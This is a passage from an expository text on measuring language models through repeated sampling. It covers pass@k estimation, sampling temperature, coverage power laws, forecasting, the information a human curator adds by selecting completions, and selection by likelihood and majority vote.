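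The estimator needs at least *k* completions per problem, and researchers usually draw more. Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem and used values of *k* up to 100.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single case. With 2 successes in 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, so the true pass@5 could be between 6% and 85%. Averaging over many problems reduces this uncertainty, but that isn't possible for a claim about a single prompt. If one of a hundred completions was excellent, the interval for the success rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

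The estimator is least informative when every attempt fails, because it then returns zero for every *k*, even though the true success rate may be higher. A model with success rate *p* fails a hundred times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A hundred failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, another hundred attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. In general, *n* failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3/*n*, so the limit is about 0.3% after a thousand failures and 0.03% after ten thousand.

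The limit stays above zero however many attempts fail. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem. So saying that a model "can" produce a correct answer means little unless we also know roughly how many attempts it needs.

### Why the best temperature tends to rise with the number of attempts

The best temperature depends on how many attempts are planned. Chen and colleagues found that for a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. They reasoned that a higher temperature makes the completions more varied, and that pass@*k* counts a set as a success if it contains one correct program, however bad the others are.

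Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that this explanation is incomplete. For any *one* problem, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* rises with *p*, so the temperature with the highest success rate on one attempt also gives the highest chance of at least one success in a hundred. More variety helps on that problem only if it makes each attempt more likely to be correct. The best temperature for a set of problems can rise with *k* only if the problems respond to temperature differently.

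Jeong's example has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. As the temperature *t* rises from 0 to 1, the success rate falls from 60% to 30% on the easy problems and rises from 25% to 40% on the hard ones. The table compares *t* = 0 with *t* = 0.78, where the success rate is 37% on both kinds.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage at *t* = 0 | Coverage at *t* = 0.78 | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
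| 1 | 42.5% | 36.7% | 0 |
| 5 | 87.6% | 89.8% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 99.0% | 0.67 |

With one attempt, the losses on the easy problems outweigh the gains on the hard ones. With ten, the model solves nearly all the easy problems at either temperature, so the result depends on the hard ones. This happens because a small change in temperature changes pass@*k* on one problem by *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) times the change in *p*. With one attempt, this factor is 1 for every problem. With a hundred, it is about 37 for a problem with a 1% success rate and practically zero for one with a 50% rate.

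The best temperature can also fall as the number of attempts, *k*, grows. In Jeong's second example, four-fifths of the problems are hard, and a higher temperature raises the success rate on them from 20% to 80% while lowering the rate on the easy fifth from 70% to 10%. The best temperature is 1 for a single attempt and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 with very many. This happens because coverage depends more on the problems with the lowest success rates as attempts are added, and at high temperatures those are the formerly easy ones. Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls as *k* grows if two conditions hold. A rise in temperature must help the problems with low success rates at least as much, in proportion, as those with high rates, and coverage at each *k* must have a single peak as the temperature changes. The proof doesn't show whether real models meet these conditions,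 and Jeong ran no experiments on models.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) report measurements that partly fill the gap. They tested four open models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 completions at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as the temperature varied. On some questions, the model was always right near temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose. On the others, it was always wrong near zero, improved up to some temperature and then declined. This second group included many easy questions on which the most likely answer was wrong but a little randomness was enough to avoid it.

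To compare questions, they define a question's hardness as −1/ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds at the question's best temperature. This is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If *p* is 1%, the hardness is about 100. With *k* attempts, the choice of temperature matters mainly for questions whose hardness is close to *k*, because much harder questions will probably go unsolved at any temperature and much easier ones will probably be solved at any sensible temperature. The questions for which the choice matters span roughly a factor of 20 in hardness.

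Different questions have different best temperatures, so mixing temperatures could help. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture and found that it beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of *k*. But a single temperature chosen to suit *k* recovered most of the gain. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures and we divide the attempts equally between those temperatures. Each question then gets only half as many attempts at its best setting. Dividing them helps only if a compromise temperature would cut the success rate on both questions to less than half its peak, and for most of the questions they studied, the rate would not fall that far.

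A comparison of two models should therefore take into account the temperature used for each score. A temperature chosen for single attempts will usually understate how good the best of a hundred completions could be, while the typical completion will usually look worse than it could if the temperature was chosen for a hundred attempts.

### Up to ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues applied this procedure on a large scale in 2024. The models they tested are now old, but the results still show clearly that a model can generate a correct completion (coverage) without the selection method picking it.

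| Task | Problems | How they checked a completion | Most attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 128 | Final answer against a key | 10,000 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 128 | Final answer against a key | 10,000 |
| MiniF2F-MATH, formal proofs | 130 | The proof checker Lean | 10,000 |
| CodeContests, competitive programming | 140 | Test inputs and outputs | 10,000 |
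| SWE-bench Lite, repairs to real software | 300 | The project's own unit tests | 250 |

On the first four tasks they mainly used two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. On the software repairs they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, another open model, and each attempt was a whole session in which the model found and edited files through a program. On all five tasks, coverage rose steadily with the number of attempts.

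On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. The repeated attempts had an advantage in this comparison, because the tests that decided the score also picked out the successful repair. A programmer with a new bug often has no such tests. Still, many attempts with a weaker model can include correct repairs for more problems than one attempt with a stronger model solves. They can also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

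If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving each problem, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. In fact, five attempts solved 29.6% and 250 solved 56%, so the model must have succeeded often on some problems and rarely or never on others.

On MATH, an answer key showed whether any completion was correct. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of selecting an answer without the key: a vote, which returned the most common answer; a reward model, a second model trained to score completions; and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The table gives the results for the smaller Llama model.

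| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Selection method with the largest gain | 40.50% | 41.41% |

With 10,000 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one correct answer for 126 of the 128 problems, but this selection method returned a correct answer for only 53. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, by about 15 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of the returned answers by less than one point, mainly because the new correct answers were too rare to win a vote and the reward model failed to find them. Reporting only coverage could suggest that the model had nearly mastered the problems, while reporting only accuracy could hide the correct answers that the extra attempts produced.

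Brown and colleagues also found that, as the number of attempts *k* grew, the logarithm of coverage often followed a power law, meaning it was roughly proportional to *k* raised to a fixed power. This formula fit most combinations of model and task well, but it fit poorly for the smaller Llama model on formal proofs.

### Why coverage rises so slowly

The power law is puzzling because, for a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls much faster as attempts are added. With a success rate of 2%, that chance is 13% after 100 attempts, 1.8% after 200 and 0.2% after 300. This decay is exponential, so every additional hundred attempts divides the failure rate by the same factor, whereas under a power law the attempts must double each time to divide it by a constant factor. If the share of unsolved problems is inversely proportional to the square root of *k*, going from 100 to 200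 attempts lowers it by only 29%, and halving it means going from 100 to 400.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true. It reanalyzes Brown and colleagues' data on 128 MATH problems, using completions from Pythia, a family of small open models. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the arithmetic implies. The average failure rate across problems still followed a power law, because a small fraction of the problems had extremely low success rates and kept the average high long after the model had solved the rest.

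Two problems are enough to show the beginnings of this. Let one have a success rate of 0.5 and the other 0.001.

| Attempts | Chance of solving the first | Chance of solving the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With only two problems, the average rises in steps. It climbs quickly to a half, hardly moves between 10 and 100 attempts, and then climbs again. If there are many problems, with success rates spread between a tenth and a thousandth, the steps merge into a smooth, slow rise.

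The theorem says how many problems with tiny success rates it takes. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of success rates across the problems, so that a high value of *f* near zero means that many problems have a success rate close to zero. Suppose that for small *p* the density is approximately *C* × *p*^(*b* − 1), where *C* and *b* are positive constants. Then for large *k*,

−log(pass@*k*) ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × *k*^(−*b*)

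Here pass@*k* is the average over all the problems, and the gamma function Γ(*b*) is a constant for a given *b*. When coverage is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If coverage follows a power law with exponent *b*, then the density of success rates must have this form near zero.

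The main step is to write the unsolved share as an average over the problems. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to *e*^(−*kp*), and so

∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) d*p* ≈ *C* ∫ *e*^(−*kp*) *p*^(*b* − 1) d*p* = *C* × Γ(*b*) × *k*^(−*b*)

Each problem contributes an exponential, and adding up exponentials with very different decay rates gives a power law. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* is 1, and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. If they are concentrated near zero, *b* is smaller. At *b* = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

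The exponent therefore depends as much on the set of problems as on the model. Removing the problems with the lowest success rates from a benchmark would make coverage rise faster, even if the model stayed the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks tend to have a spread of success rates that produces a power law because their designers avoid making all the problems too easy or all too hard. They also suggest that researchers may pay more attention to results that form a neat law. So a power law on one benchmark is only weak evidence that another will show the same curve.

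The trend also can't continue forever on a finite set of problems. Once *k* is large enough that the problem with the lowest success rate dominates the unsolved share, that share starts to fall exponentially. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100%.

### How far beyond the data a forecast can go

With 200 completions per problem, one can estimate pass@100 directly, but estimating pass@10,000 requires extrapolation. The usual method was to estimate coverage at several small values of *k*, plot the results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found this unreliable. The points all come from the same completions, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much less certain than others. More seriously, the power law that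 the straight line assumes may hold only for large *k*, in which case a line fitted at small *k* predicts coverage at large *k* poorly.

Their alternative follows from the theorem. They estimate how the success rates are distributed and calculate coverage from that, instead of extending the curve. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes a problem has in a given number of attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and then average 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the fitted distribution. Near zero, a beta density is proportional to *p*^(α − 1), so α corresponds to the exponent *b* in the theorem. The method can include problems with no successes because it treats each one as zero successes in *n* attempts, without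 assuming that its success rate is exactly zero.

They also changed how attempts are divided among problems. Learning whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% barely improves the estimate of coverage at *k* = 1,000, because the model will solve it either way. Their procedure always gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far and, in a tie, to the one with the fewest attempts.

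To test the forecasts, Kazdan and colleagues used existing sets of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH and CodeContests. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its predictions with the full set. The straight-line method often predicted coverage above 100%, which is impossible. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the success rates into bins before fitting a distribution, did better but consistently underestimated coverage at large *k*. The beta-binomial method came closest to the true values across models and datasets.

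This is good evidence that a careful forecast can extend somewhat beyond the data, perhaps from dozens of attempts per problem to a thousand. It is weaker evidence for larger jumps, because the test compared forecasts against results from 10,000 attempts per problem and so couldn't distinguish success rates much below one in ten thousand. Kazdan and colleagues note that leading AI companies may need forecasts several orders of magnitude further out.

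Measurements by Orly and colleagues suggest why such forecasts are hard. At 10,000 attempts, the problems that still affect the result are mostly those with success rates between about 0.002% and 0.03%. In a pilot with 100 attempts per problem, nearly all of these problems would have no successes.

Suppose a pilot makes 20 attempts at each of 50 hard problems and none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. We would expect this result if the success rate on these problems were 0.001%, but it would also happen 37% of the time if the rate were 0.1%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the model would solve about 10% of the problems at least once in the first case and nearly all of them in the second. The pilot results are little help in choosing between these rates, so a forecast depends almost entirely on how the forecaster assumes success rates are distributed near zero.

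The beta distribution makes the strong assumption that every problem has some chance of being solved, so the predicted coverage always approaches 100% as the attempts increase. Real models may not behave this way within any practical number of attempts. When Brown and colleagues gave eight Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of the CodeContests problems, none of the models solved any of them. A forecaster could fit a curve to those zeros, but couldn't tell from them whether the first success was likely to come after twenty thousand attempts or twenty billion.

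## What a hand-picked completion shows about the model

Researchers can use unit tests and answer keys to count successes in programming and mathematics. For poems, essays and dialogues, a person usually has to read and judge the completions, and everyone else sees only the one this person liked best. Early users of GPT-3 disagreed about whether such a text was evidence about the model or about the person who picked it. Researchers can settle part of that dispute with arithmetic, because choosing among completions can add only a strictly limited amount to a model's work.

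### How many poems one has to read

In 2020 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who had generated poetry with a series of language models, proposed a rough measure of their progress based on how many completions a person must read to find one worth showing to others. This gives a curation ratio, the ratio of completions kept to completions generated. A program that typed random letters would need an astronomical number of attempts to produce a page of Shakespeare, while a reasonably intelligent person can write a plausible page in one attempt.

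| Source of the text | Completions read per good one |
|---|---|
| Markov chain, which picks each word from counts of what followed the previous few | Millions, for a coherent page |
| Char-RNN, an older neural network that writes letter by letter | Thousands, for a pleasing page |
| Smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | A few hundred, for a good poem |
| Largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 50 to 100 |
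| GPT-3 (175 billion), once the prompt was right | 3 to 5 |

The figures for the two oldest methods are order-of-magnitude guesses, while those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from Gwern's reading. They reflect one person's taste, and the standard shifts from a coherent page to a good poem. GPT-3's lead is more impressive because Gwern had trained the largest GPT-2 further on poetry, and GPT-3 had no such training. But the GPT-3 figure leaves out the completions Gwern read while looking for a good prompt. Still, a fall from hundreds to about four is too large for taste to explain.

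### Presence and absence of knowledge

Gwern concluded from this experience that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. One good completion shows that the model can produce it. One bad completion may be due to the prompt, the settings or an unlucky draw, so what matters is whether *any* prompt works. Gwern compares this to giving a child an intelligence test, where a child is unlikely to get a top score by accident but can easily get a low one from boredom or fear of the psychologist. Before saying that a model lacks an ability, critics should therefore try several prompts and settings and look at where the completions go wrong.

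Gwern gives the example of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of GPT-3, who put many questions to AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3, and collected the ones it got wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave those questions to GPT-3 itself, it got half of them right. This probably overstates the difference between the two systems, because some of the original failures may have been bad luck that a second try on the game would have fixed. Either way, the first failure was poor evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

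The claim about absence is correct, but a long run of failures does make a high success rate unlikely for that prompt and those settings. It doesn't show how the model would do with a better prompt.

Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a text can be possible for a model but too unlikely to appear in practice. A good completion is therefore interesting only if it suggests that the model had more than a tiny chance of producing it. The more completions someone had to discard to find it, the weaker that evidence is.

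### The case for crediting the person who chose

Gwern mentions the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library that holds every possible book. A reader who walked out of it with *Hamlet* would in effect have written *Hamlet*, because the choice of that book over the nonsense around it was entirely the reader's. Someone who doubts GPT-3 can argue that a curated poem is similar, because a program that babbles fluently will sometimes make sense by chance, and the person who recognises the sensible passages supplies the sense. Choosing can also hide how soon a model loses coherence, which is the weakness readers most want to know about. If a user picks each reply in a long dialogue from several candidates, the dialogue may stay coherent for much longer than it would have without the user's choices.

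A *New Yorker* essay that Willison (2024) quotes gives a more general reason to credit the person who picks the completion. It describes art as the result of many choices, perhaps ten thousand for a ten-thousand-word story. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred choices, and the program has to make the rest. By this standard, someone who reads hundreds of drafts and keeps one has contributed more than someone who accepts the first, but it isn't obvious how much more.

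nost raised a related worry about prompts. A user who tries many wordings and works out why each one failed is adding knowledge of the language and the task, so the results measure the person and the model together. nost did not push this very far, since a prompt that works on every version of a task surely shows that the model can do the task. But it does make comparisons between models unreliable, because people may have spent far more effort on prompts for the larger one.

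nost's main objection to the curation ratio was different. The ratio counts failures without showing how they happen, which is the same problem as with the half-failed mathematics test. Imagine two models that each write one good story in five. The first model's other four are dull but sound, while in the second model's other four, dead characters turn up alive. The ratio is the same, but most people would trust the first model much more with a new task.

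Other averages also hide variation between completions. nost considers a report that people can tell a model's articles from human ones only 52% of the time. Readers comparing pairs of articles, one human and one machine-made, would get the same 52% if 4% of the machine's articles were obviously absurd and they guessed on the rest, so the figure doesn't show that every article was nearly perfect.

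A curator's standard may also drift over months of reading completions. A mistake that surprised nost the first time no longer stood out by the fortieth. Two people could therefore report quite different ratios for the same model. nost mentions that janus, another pseudonymous user of GPT-3, had expanded on Gwern's ratio, but a more careful count would not answer the main objection, because the ratio measures how much selection a model needs and can't be used to predict what the model will do when it fails.

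### The most that one choice can add

How much selection contributes is easier to settle. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the model produces a particular completion *y* in one attempt, and let *Q*(*y*) be the probability that best-of-*N* selection returns it. The selector can return *y* only if *y* is among the *N* completions. Each of them has probability *q*(*y*) of being *y*, so the chance that at least one of them is *y* can't exceed the sum of those *N* probabilities. Therefore

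*Q*(*y*) ≤ *N* × *q*(*y*)

The proof assumes nothing about the selector, so it holds regardless of the selector's skill. It also applies to a group of completions, such as all the excellent ones. If a model writes something excellent once in a million attempts, a selector choosing from a thousand completions has at most a one in a thousand chance of finding an excellent one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for a selector that ranks completions without ties. Let *F* be the chance that a single draw ranks no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻ the chance that it ranks strictly lower, so that *F* − *F*⁻ = *q*(*y*). The selector returns *y* when all *N* draws rank no higher than *y* but not all of them rank lower. Hence

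*Q*(*y*) = *F*^*N* − (*F*⁻)^*N*

For a rare completion at the top of the ranking, this probability is close to *N* × *q*(*y*). For one in the middle, it is far smaller than *q*(*y*), because many draws almost always include a better one.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that if a method raises no completion's probability by more than a factor of *M*, it can't beat keeping only the top 1/*M* of what the model writes. Picking one of a thousand completions raises no completion's probability by more than a factor of a thousand, so the pick can be no better, on average, than the best thousandth of what the model writes.

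### Counting the selector's share in bits

The base-2 logarithm of the factor of *N* gives the amount of information in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so doubling a completion's probability takes one bit. Choosing one of *N* completions adds at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand completions.

If each of the story's ten thousand choices were between two equally likely words, the story would contain 10,000 bits. Someone who picks the best of a thousand such stories supplies about ten of those bits. The selection may still determine whether the story is any good, since most of a story's bits settle details of wording. But the selector can't have supplied the plot, the characters and the sentences, because ten bits would fix only about two letters in a string of random letters.

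The average contribution is smaller than the maximum. Statisticians measure it by the relative entropy (or KL divergence), which is the average of log(*Q*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) over the completions that the selector returns. Beirami and colleagues prove that, in natural units, this is at most

log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

To see where this comes from, give each completion a rank *v* between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. A single draw has a rank spread evenly over that range. The highest of *N* ranks has density *N* × *v*^(*N* − 1), so the average log ratio is

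∫ *N* *v*^(*N* − 1) log(*N* *v*^(*N* − 1)) d*v* = log *N* + (*N* − 1) × (−1/*N*)

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If there are two equally likely answers, choosing adds at most one bit however many completions one draws, but the formula's value keeps growing. In their tests with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the formula's value was already well above their closer estimates at about 20 draws for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", to which the model gives few likely answers.

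The original proof assumed that there are finitely many completions and that no two receive the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a proof that needs neither assumption. Mroueh also shows that if the scores of the model's completions have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *N* completions scores on average at most σ × √(2(log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*)) above the model's mean.

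| Completions to choose from | Most that choosing can add to one completion | Most it can add on average | Ceiling on the average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 2.0 bits | 1.7 σ |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.7 σ |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.5 bits | 3.4 σ |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 11.8 bits | 4.1 σ |

Increasing the number of completions from 100 to 10,000 raises the ceiling on the score by only about half. According to Mroueh, the score can exceed that ceiling only if the model's own scores have heavier tails, however clever the selection method. So if the best of a hundred poems is far better than the typical one, much of the reason must be that the model's poems vary a great deal.

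Gwern's ratios can also be converted to bits. Gwern read until something good appeared, which is slightly different from choosing the best of a fixed number. If a share *p* of completions pass, this procedure multiplies the probability of each passing completion by exactly 1/*p*, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits of selection. Getting a good poem took about 8 bits with the smallest GPT-2, about 6 with the largest, and about 2 with GPT-3. With GPT-3, the person's selection still contributed to the result, but no more than a choice among four options would.

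These limits apply only to choosing among completions. A prompt can contain any amount of information, including the answer. Editing can also add a lot. If the user types in a word that the model gave a probability of one in 10,000, that single correction adds about 13 bits, more than choosing among a thousand complete drafts. So when a text is described as "one of ten, with light editing", most of the human contribution may have come from the editing.

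### Choosing at every step

In many early demonstrations, a person chose among completions repeatedly as the text grew. The *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, an introduction to janus's collected essays, describes Loom, a tool janus built for this purpose. Loom generates several continuations of a text, the user picks one, and Loom then continues the longer text in several ways. janus used it to explore stories and to string good passages together. The base model code-davinci-002 wrote the long essay *language ex machina* in this way from a single heading. According to the essay's introduction, a person curated it on Loom and made occasional small edits.

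Choosing one of four paragraphs adds at most 2 bits, so twenty such choices in a row add at most 40. Matching that maximum by choosing among whole drafts would take 4²⁰ drafts, or about 1.1 trillion, but the person using Loom has read only 80 paragraphs, the length of four drafts.

Suppose that each new paragraph has a 50% chance of being acceptable if the text before it is acceptable. A complete draft of twenty acceptable paragraphs then appears about once in a million attempts, and choosing the best of four drafts raises the chance to at most four in a million. If the user instead picks from four candidates at every paragraph, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and all twenty succeed 28% of the time. The user reads the same amount of text either way, but picking at every paragraph lets them discard a bad paragraph before the model continues from it.

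The trillion is an upper limit, and the average is much lower. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average shift from stepwise selection is at most the number of steps times the shift from one step. For twenty choices among four, that limit is about 18 bits, the same as the average shift from choosing among roughly 900,000 whole drafts. Stepwise selection also makes the user judge each paragraph before seeing what follows, so they may reject a dull opening to what would have been the best essay. The bit count doesn't measure this weakness.

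Even so, the critics' argument is much stronger here. Forty bits is a small part of the information in a twenty-paragraph essay, but it can be enough to make an incoherent model look coherent. To judge how much the selection contributed, a reader needs both the number of steps and the number of candidates at each step, because "I generated it with a few retries" could mean 2 bits of selection or 40.

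### When ten bits are enough

So far the arithmetic has mostly favoured Gwern, because someone who picks one whole draft adds so little, but some tasks need very little. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses uniformly has one chance in a thousand of being right. A thousand independent guesses include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Specifying one of a thousand numbers takes about 10 bits, which is as much as a choice among a thousand completions can supply. If the right answer is among the guesses, someone with the answer key could pick it out and present it as evidence that the program can do mathematics.

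Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests, where ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a training method, therefore leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its comparisons of pass@*k*. This is sensible, but guessing can also succeed on tests without printed options. *INFUSER* keeps the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and counts up to 128 attempts. Uniform guessing would succeed on 12% of such questions. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits *k* to 32, arguing that more attempts let flawed reasoning reach the right answer by chance. With 32 attempts, uniform guessing would succeed on about 3% of the contest's questions.

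One can estimate how much guessing contributes to a score. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) supposes that a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If *c* is the chance that a guess is right, the model's accuracy *a* on one attempt is

*a* = *K* + (1 − *K*) × *c*, which gives *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

A share *K*/*a* of the correct answers then comes from knowledge and the rest from luck. On a test with four options, a model with 40% accuracy knows only 20% of the answers, so half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. With ten options, the same accuracy would mean it knows a third of the answers, and only about one in six of its correct answers would be a lucky guess.

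Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. If the model always answers the 20% of questions it knows correctly and makes ten fresh guesses among four options on each of the others, its coverage is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.94, or about 95%. Nearly all of the increase from 40% with one attempt is luck. This calculation simplifies the split between knowing and guessing, since real models often have partial knowledge and can rule out some options, but it is a quick way to check a surprising score.

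Guessing is not a plausible explanation for a long correct proof, even one picked from a thousand completions. Suppose a proof has twenty steps and a fluent guesser finds the right next step one time in ten. Its chance of completing the proof is one in 10²⁰ on a single attempt, and at most one in 10¹⁷ over a thousand attempts.

Stepwise selection would change this conclusion. Someone who already knew the proof could draw candidates for each step until the right one appeared, finishing after about 200 draws. The selector would have contributed about 66 bits, enough to explain the guesser's entire success. The same proof could therefore be strong evidence of the model's ability if it came from a thousand independent attempts, but almost no evidence if someone selected it step by step from 200 draws.

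### Choosing a fair comparison

Whether luck could explain a good completion depends on what we compare the model with. If the claim is that a model understands medicine, the comparison should be with a model that writes equally fluent medical prose without understanding medicine, using the same number of attempts and the same selector. Beating random typing shows only that the model can spell. Almost any model would look brilliant by that comparison, because a program choosing at random among 27 characters would produce a given 20-character phrase only about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts.

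The table gives an invented example. Excellent answers make up 5% of completions from a model that understands the subject and 0.1% of those from a fluent model that does not. A selector who can recognise an excellent answer reads *N* completions from each model.

| *N* | Finds one from the model that understands | Finds one from the fluent model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
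| 10 | 40% | 1.0% | 40 |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The ratio measures how strongly an excellent answer favours the first model over the second. An excellent answer on the first attempt is good evidence of understanding, but the same answer picked from a thousand is barely evidence, and picked from ten thousand it is worthless. If the fluent model's rate were one in a trillion, as it might be for a long proof, an excellent answer picked from a thousand would still favour understanding by about a billion to one. How much a large *N* weakens the evidence therefore depends on how often the fluent model would succeed.

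Reporting how many completions succeeded would also help. In a thousand completions from each model, we would expect about fifty excellent ones from the first and one from the second. That difference is easy to see, even though both sets probably contain at least one excellent completion.

Models that write fluently but know nothing about the subject are hard to find, since models learn language and facts from the same text. For short answers, researchers can instead mark the model's answers to one problem with the key to another. The score then reflects the model's habits, such as a preference for small round numbers, but not anything it worked out about the problem. Those habits can matter a lot, because if a model can narrow the answer to a hundred plausible numbers without solving anything, at least one of a hundred random guesses will be right about 63% of the time. For longer work,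 researchers can read the reasoning to see whether it supports the answer.

### What the model can produce and what a user can get

Gwern and the critics were partly answering different questions. Gwern wanted to know whether the model can produce a text like this, which depends on how often the model succeeds compared with a fluent guesser. If the model succeeds much more often, it doesn't matter that an expert had to find the good completion, because choosing a completion doesn't add content to it.

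A person deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know whether someone without expertise can get a good completion from it, which depends on how well that person can tell good completions from bad ones. Suppose a model answers a difficult legal question a hundred times, and two answers are good, 18 sound convincing but are wrong, and 80 are obviously bad. A lawyer can find the good ones. A client who can reject only the obviously bad ones and picks at random from the rest has a 10% chance of getting a good answer, and a client who can't tell them apart at all has a 2% chance. An answer chosen by the lawyer would therefore mislead either client about what to expect.

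The gap between the two conclusions depends on the task. To pick the right number out of a thousand guesses, the selector usually has to know the answer or solve the problem, and so needs nearly all the expertise. Many people can recognise a good joke that they could never have written. A proof checker can recognise a correct formal proof, so a user who understands none of the mathematics can still obtain one if the model produces it and somebody has stated the theorem correctly.

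## Picking out a good completion without an answer key

A proof checker can find the one correct proof among a thousand attempts, but most tasks have no such checker. Someone choosing among a thousand essays or diagnoses has to use less reliable methods, and drawing more completions doesn't make the good ones easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a simple task in which a model chooses equally often among several actions, exactly one of which is a mistake. However many times the model draws, the mistake turns up as often as every other action, so the completions don't show which action to avoid. To do better than chance, a selector needs information from elsewhere, such as a test or a reviewer who knows the subject.

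### Likelihood and voting

The selectors that need the least compute use only what the model supplies. One of them scores each completion by its likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This favours short texts, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, a text of 100 tokens has a probability of about one in 38,000 and a text of 200 tokens about one in 1.4 billion. Averaging over the tokens removes most of this bias but not the larger problem, which is that the most likely answer can be wrong, as it was on many of the easy questions that Orly and colleagues studied.

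A majority vote returns the answer that the most completions reach. It doesn't need probabilities, only answers short enough to compare. The correct answer can win with less than half of the completions, as long as no wrong answer is more common. Suppose 30% of completions are correct, 20% agree on one wrong answer, and the rest are spread over many others. A vote over 100 completions then returns the correct answer about 92% of the time.

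Now suppose that 40% agree on the wrong answer instead of 20%.

| Completions | At least one is correct | The vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | about one time in nine |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | less than one time in 10,000 |

Ten votes do slightly better than one because the scattered answers rarely win the vote. Beyond that, each additional vote makes the system more likely to return the wrong answer, even though the set of completions almost always contains the correct one. Strong agreement among completions therefore shows which answer the model gives most often, and whether that answer is correct depends on the question.

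### Tests that accept wrong answers

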